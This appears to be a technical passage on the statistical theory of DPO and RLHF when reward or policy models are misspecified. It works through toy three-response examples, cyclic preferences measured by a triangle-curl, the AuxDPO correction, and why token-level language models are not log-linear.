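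| Pairs in which politeness differs | Limit w° | Polite responses from DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polite response more detailed in 90%, less in 10% | 2.03 | 88% |
| More detailed in 50%, less in 50% | 0.45 | 61% |
| More detailed in 10%, less in 90% | −0.68 | 34% |
| Independent draws from a uniform π0 | 0.71 | 67% |

The best policy this model can produce has w = 1 and gives polite responses 73% of the time. In the third row, DPO makes the model ruder than π0 and lowers the expected reward by 0.16.

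In the second row, omitting detail shrinks the weight on politeness even though the two features are uncorrelated. This happens because averaging over pairs with different levels of detail flattens the logistic curve, much as random label flips do. In linear regression, omitting an uncorrelated feature would leave the weight on politeness unbiased.

The parameter bound of Zhu and colleagues still holds when the linear model is wrong, but it bounds the distance to a different parameter. For a fixed set of pairs, let w° minimise the expected loss over the allowed parameters. If w° is not on the boundary of the allowed set, the linear model's systematic errors cancel in the gradient at w°, leaving only the label noise, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The data norm of ŵ − w° therefore still shrinks as 1/√n, but w° may correspond to a poor policy.

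### A small β does not remove the error

Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can escape this kind of error and RLHF cannot. They assume that some linear reward lies within ε_app of r* for every prompt and response. Leaving out coverage factors, they bound the reward gap against the best unpenalised policy by

- D + order √(d/n) + 2ε_app for RLHF, and
- D + order d/(βn) + min(2ε_app, order β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*)) for DPO.

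D is the difference between the reward gap and the regularised gap, and π_θ* is the best log-linear fit to π*. Nika and colleagues conclude that if β is of order 1/√n and the KL divergence stays bounded, DPO's last term vanishes as n grows, while RLHF's 2ε_app term remains.

If the reward and the policy use the same features, the methods return the same policy at every β, so this cannot be a real difference between them.

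*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the claim also fails for DPO alone. Responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 1 and 0, and π0 is uniform. There is one feature, with values 1, −1 and 0, so the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Comparisons of A with C push the weight up as much as comparisons of B with C push it down. A and B win equally often against each other, which pulls the weight towards zero. The limit is w° = 0, which stays zero when divided by β, so DPO returns the uniform policy at every β, with a reward gap of 1/3.

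The bound's behaviour depends on what "best fit" means. If π_θ* is the log-linear policy with the highest J, it nearly always gives A (or nearly always B) when β is small. Its KL divergence from π* is then about log 2, so with β = 1/√n every term of the bound goes to zero while the actual gap stays at 1/3. If π_θ* is instead the policy that DPO converges to, β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) equals its regularised gap, which approaches 1/3 as β falls, so the KL divergence grows without bound.

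Nika and colleagues also assume in the same analysis that π* is log-linear. The KL divergence is then zero for every β, so β needs no tuning. DPO is protected in that case because its policy class is rich enough to contain π*.

### Wrong reward class or wrong policy class

Reward and policy models often differ in size, so one model class may be adequate when the other is not. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO using the regularised objective J, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

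| Reward class contains r* | Policy class contains π* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds π*, RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Same policy if the classes match, otherwise either may do better |

The policy and reward classes match if the policies' implied rewards, β log(π/π0), are the same functions as the rewards in the reward class, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

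The example with rewards 1, 1 and 0 illustrates the second row if the reward model can represent any reward. With β = 0.1, the unrestricted optimum has J = 0.96. RLHF reaches 0.89 by almost always giving A or almost always giving B, while DPO stays at 0.67. RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on exact optimisation. Gradient ascent that started exactly at the uniform policy would not move, because the slope of J is zero there, and if β exceeds 1/3 the uniform policy is a local maximum.

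In the third row, the reward still uses the single feature, but the policy can be anything. RLHF then learns a constant reward and returns π0, with J = 0.67. DPO does better, with J = 0.96, because its class is larger.

The examples for the last row show only that either method can outperform the other. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which happens to favour A over B, and RLHF reaches J = 0.73 while DPO reaches 0.67. In another, DPO beats RLHF by about 0.000005.

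When the reward and policy classes match and are both wrong, sampling from the updated policy can improve the policy that DPO converges to. Shi and colleagues change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and θ between −2 and 2. DPO on uniform pairs then gives the best response 59% of the time, and online DPO gives it 87% of the time. B is nearly always preferred to C, which pushes θ in the wrong direction. Online DPO does better because the updated policy rarely draws that pair.

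New samples do not help when A and B both have reward 12. Shi and colleagues find numerically that online DPO stays at the uniform policy, even with a sampler designed to make the DPO gradient follow the gradient of J. The sampler works only where the logistic function is nearly straight. The tangent to the logistic function at zero reaches a win probability of 1 at a reward difference of only 2, but leaving the uniform policy raises J only if the difference exceeds 3.

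Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment with GPT-2-large on a safety data set. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. But in the second comparison, DPO's loss used exact preference probabilities from the true reward model, while the weak reward model was trained on the data set's labels, so part of DPO's advantage may come from better labels.

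### A correction for the missing part of the reward

DPO can rank the responses wrongly when the three features are still 1, −1 and 0 but the rewards are 1, 2 and 0. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* considers data in which nearly all comparisons are between A and C. The fitted weight is then close to 1. With β = 1, the policy gives A 67% of the time and B, the best response, only 9%. Its expected reward is 0.85, compared with 1 for π0. This happens despite good coverage, since π0 gives every response a probability of one third.

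If the other two pairs are equally common, the weight has the wrong sign only if A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. Independent draws from the uniform π0 would make all three pairs equally common and give a weight of −0.43, which favours B.

For large β, the paper shows that the best policy in the class has a simple form. Its parameter is approximately

θ0 + (1/β) · Σ_π0⁻¹ c,

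where c is the covariance under π0 between the features and the reward, taken separately for each prompt. This is a linear regression of the reward on the features, over responses from π0. In the example it gives a weight of −0.5. Any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the features under π0 has no effect on it.

DPO instead fits a logistic regression to the pairs that annotators saw. The two regressions approximately agree if the pairs come from π0 and the reward differences are small, because the logistic function is then nearly linear. Otherwise, they can differ greatly.

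AuxDPO, the proposed correction, adds a free number c(x,y) to the implied reward of each response. These numbers have to be uncorrelated with the features under π0. In the example, this means that A and B must have the same correction, and the reward splits in only one way:

(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 · (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

AuxDPO therefore finds the weight −0.5 regardless of how often each pair is compared, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. It can still need many labels when comparisons with B are rare, because A–C comparisons alone cannot determine the weight. The paper proves more generally that AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the best parameter for J, given unlimited labels and a large enough β.

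This result does not carry over directly to real data sets. For n comparisons, AuxDPO has 2n corrections, and a penalty pushes them towards satisfying one condition per policy parameter. According to the paper, n is likely to be much smaller than the number of parameters. If the gradients for the 2n responses are then linearly independent, the corrections satisfy all the conditions only when every correction is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. Any benefit over DPO would then have to come from corrections that violate the conditions slightly. The penalty also averages over responses in the data, which may not come from π0.

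AuxDPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the benchmark itself, the figures were 46.6% and 52.0%. These results measure accuracy, so they do not show whether the corrections recovered the missing part of the reward.

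### Preferences that no reward explains

A richer reward model cannot help if no reward function fits the labels. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 73% of comparisons, the log-odds of each win are about 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are reward differences, so they must sum to zero around this cycle, but here they sum to about 3.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this sum to measure misspecification. They draw three responses to a prompt independently, from the same distribution that supplies the pairs, and sum the log-odds around the triangle. The triangle-curl, written I here, is the average square of that sum. It is zero exactly when some reward function satisfies the Bradley-Terry model. In the example with uniform draws, all three responses differ with probability 2/9, so I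 = 9 × 2/9 = 2.

The triangle-curl limits how well DPO can fit the labels. Define the excess loss as the average DPO loss minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach, including predictors that do not use a reward. If every true and fitted win probability lies between p and 1 − p, Wills and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss for an unrestricted reward function is

at least p²I/6 and at most I/24.

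For the cycle, these limits are about 0.024 and 0.083, and the best reward has an excess loss of 0.074. By symmetry, that reward is the same for all three responses, so DPO leaves π0 unchanged.

A constant reward predicts each label with 50% accuracy. A reward that ranks A above B and B above C gets the usual winner right in two of the three pairs and is 58% accurate. So the constant reward minimises DPO's loss here but doesn't predict the most labels. Wills and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best possible accuracy by √(2 × excess loss), but for this cycle the bound allows a shortfall of up to 38 percentage points.

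The policy DPO learns also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they never compare C with A, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the remaining data perfectly. With β = 1 and a uniform π0, DPO then gives A 67% of the time and C 9%, although annotators would prefer C to A. Leaving out a different pair would put a different response on top. The problem could not be detected from the data, because that would require comparisons of all three pairs.

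Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without being cyclic. If A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1, the model requires log-odds of 2 for A against C. Any other value gives a positive triangle-curl, even if everyone agrees that A is best. Pooling annotators with different tastes can cause this, as can random label flips.

Wills and colleagues separate three sources of error for neural networks with bounded outputs. For linear rewards with w of length at most B, the same argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss of the fitted reward is at most

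a/8 + I/24 + 8LB/√n + 2 log(1 + e^(2LB)) · √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

- The approximation error is a/8. Let s*(x,y) be the average log-odds that y beats another random response to the same prompt. Then a is the smallest mean squared error with which a linear reward can reproduce the differences in s*. Better features reduce it.
- The structural error is I/24, which does not depend on the features or on n.
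- The last two terms are the estimation error. With L = B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, they add up to 0.14.

This bound contains no minimum eigenvalue because it concerns predictions for pairs like those in the data. It requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution, so it does not apply to the data set with the missing pair. It also gives little information about the quality of the policy, since J is undefined when there is no true reward.

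### Why language models are not log-linear

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose only its last layer is trainable. The probability of the next token is then proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where the vector ψ depends on the text so far and on the token. Multiplying these probabilities gives

log πθ(y|x) = θ·(sum of ψ over the tokens) − sum over the tokens of log Zθ(text so far).

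The first term is linear in θ, as in a log-linear policy. But the second contains a normaliser for every token, and each depends on the preceding text. When DPO subtracts the log-probabilities of two responses, only the normalisers with the same preceding text cancel. The logit is therefore not linear in θ, unless the responses differ only in their last token.

Suppose a model writes either A and stops, or B followed by 1 or 2. Under π0, A has probability ½, and B1 and B2 have probability ¼ each. A single parameter θ is added to the logit of the token 1 after B, so B1 has probability ½σ(θ) and B2 has ½σ(−θ). If B1 has reward 1 and the others 0, a log-linear policy over whole responses can represent π* with one feature. For β = 1, π* gives B1 48% of the time, B2 17% and A 35%. The token-by-token model cannot match this, because the first token is B 65% of the time under π* but 50% of the time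 under the model for every θ.

A second parameter for the first token would solve the problem. Its correct value is log((e^(1/β) + 1)/2), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 9.3 for β = 0.1, even though the reward contains no separate term for writing B. Shi and colleagues give the general formula. At each step, π* multiplies the probability of a token under π0 by exp(q*/β) and then normalises. For the last token, q* is the reward of the complete response. For earlier tokens it is

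β · log( average of exp(q*/β) over the next token, drawn from π0 ).

The policy class has to represent q*, which depends on π0 and β as well as the reward, so a linear reward does not guarantee that the policy is well-specified. Shi and colleagues also construct a two-token task in which the reward is sparse but q* is not, so DPO needs more labels than reward learning.

The loss is no longer convex either. If A beats B2 in the example and β = 1, DPO's loss for that comparison is log(3 + e^θ) − log(1 + e^θ), whose second derivative at θ = 0 is −1/16. Training may therefore stop at a parameter that does not minimise the loss, even if it changes only the last layer.

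RLHF's reward model avoids this difficulty because it scores the whole response without normalisers. If only its last layer is trainable, Zhu and colleagues' parameter bound applies.

### What survives for smooth policies

Some results do not depend on linearity. The regularised gap of any policy is still β times its average KL divergence from π*. Shi and colleagues show that this gap is at most e if the reward differences implied by the policy are within e of the true ones for every pair of responses to the same prompt. The earlier bound from Hoeffding's lemma also holds and becomes e²/(8β), which is smaller than e when e is below 8β. For a language model, however, e is the largest error over an enormous number of pairs, most of which no annotator has seen.

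The rest of the theory holds only near θ0, where the implied reward of a smooth policy is approximately linear in θ − θ0. There, the gradient of the log-probability replaces φ, and the covariance of gradient differences replaces Σ. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that, for any tolerance, a large enough β keeps the approximation error below it throughout a neighbourhood that contains the DPO solution. This is because the parameter change needed to express a given reward shrinks as 1/β, so the second-order term, β times the square of that change, also shrinks as 1/β.

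In the token example, a parameter change of 2/β would give B1 an implied reward of 1 if the linear approximation were exact. The actual implied reward is 0.95 for β = 10, 0.57 for β = 1 and 0.07 for β = 0.1. The approximation is therefore useless in this example at β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

For a fixed β, standard large-sample theory also describes the estimate around its limit, without requiring that limit to be near θ0. It needs a unique minimiser of the population loss, positive curvature there in every identifiable direction, and an optimiser that finds the corresponding minimum on the sample. The error of θ̂ around the limit then shrinks as 1/√n, with covariance

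H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n,

where H is the second derivative of the population loss and G is the covariance of the gradient from one comparison. If the model is correct, H and G are equal and the covariance is H⁻¹/n. If it is wrong, that simpler formula can give misleading standard errors.

The 1/n rate for the regularised gap, as in the trace bound of Han and colleagues, also requires J to have zero slope at the limit. When the limit is not the best policy in the class, the slope is generally not zero, and the estimation error changes J by order 1/√n. The gap at the limit remains however large n is.

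A large β makes the linear theory more accurate but limits how much training can increase the expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of π* exceeds that of π0 by at most 1/(4β), which is 0.025 for β = 10.
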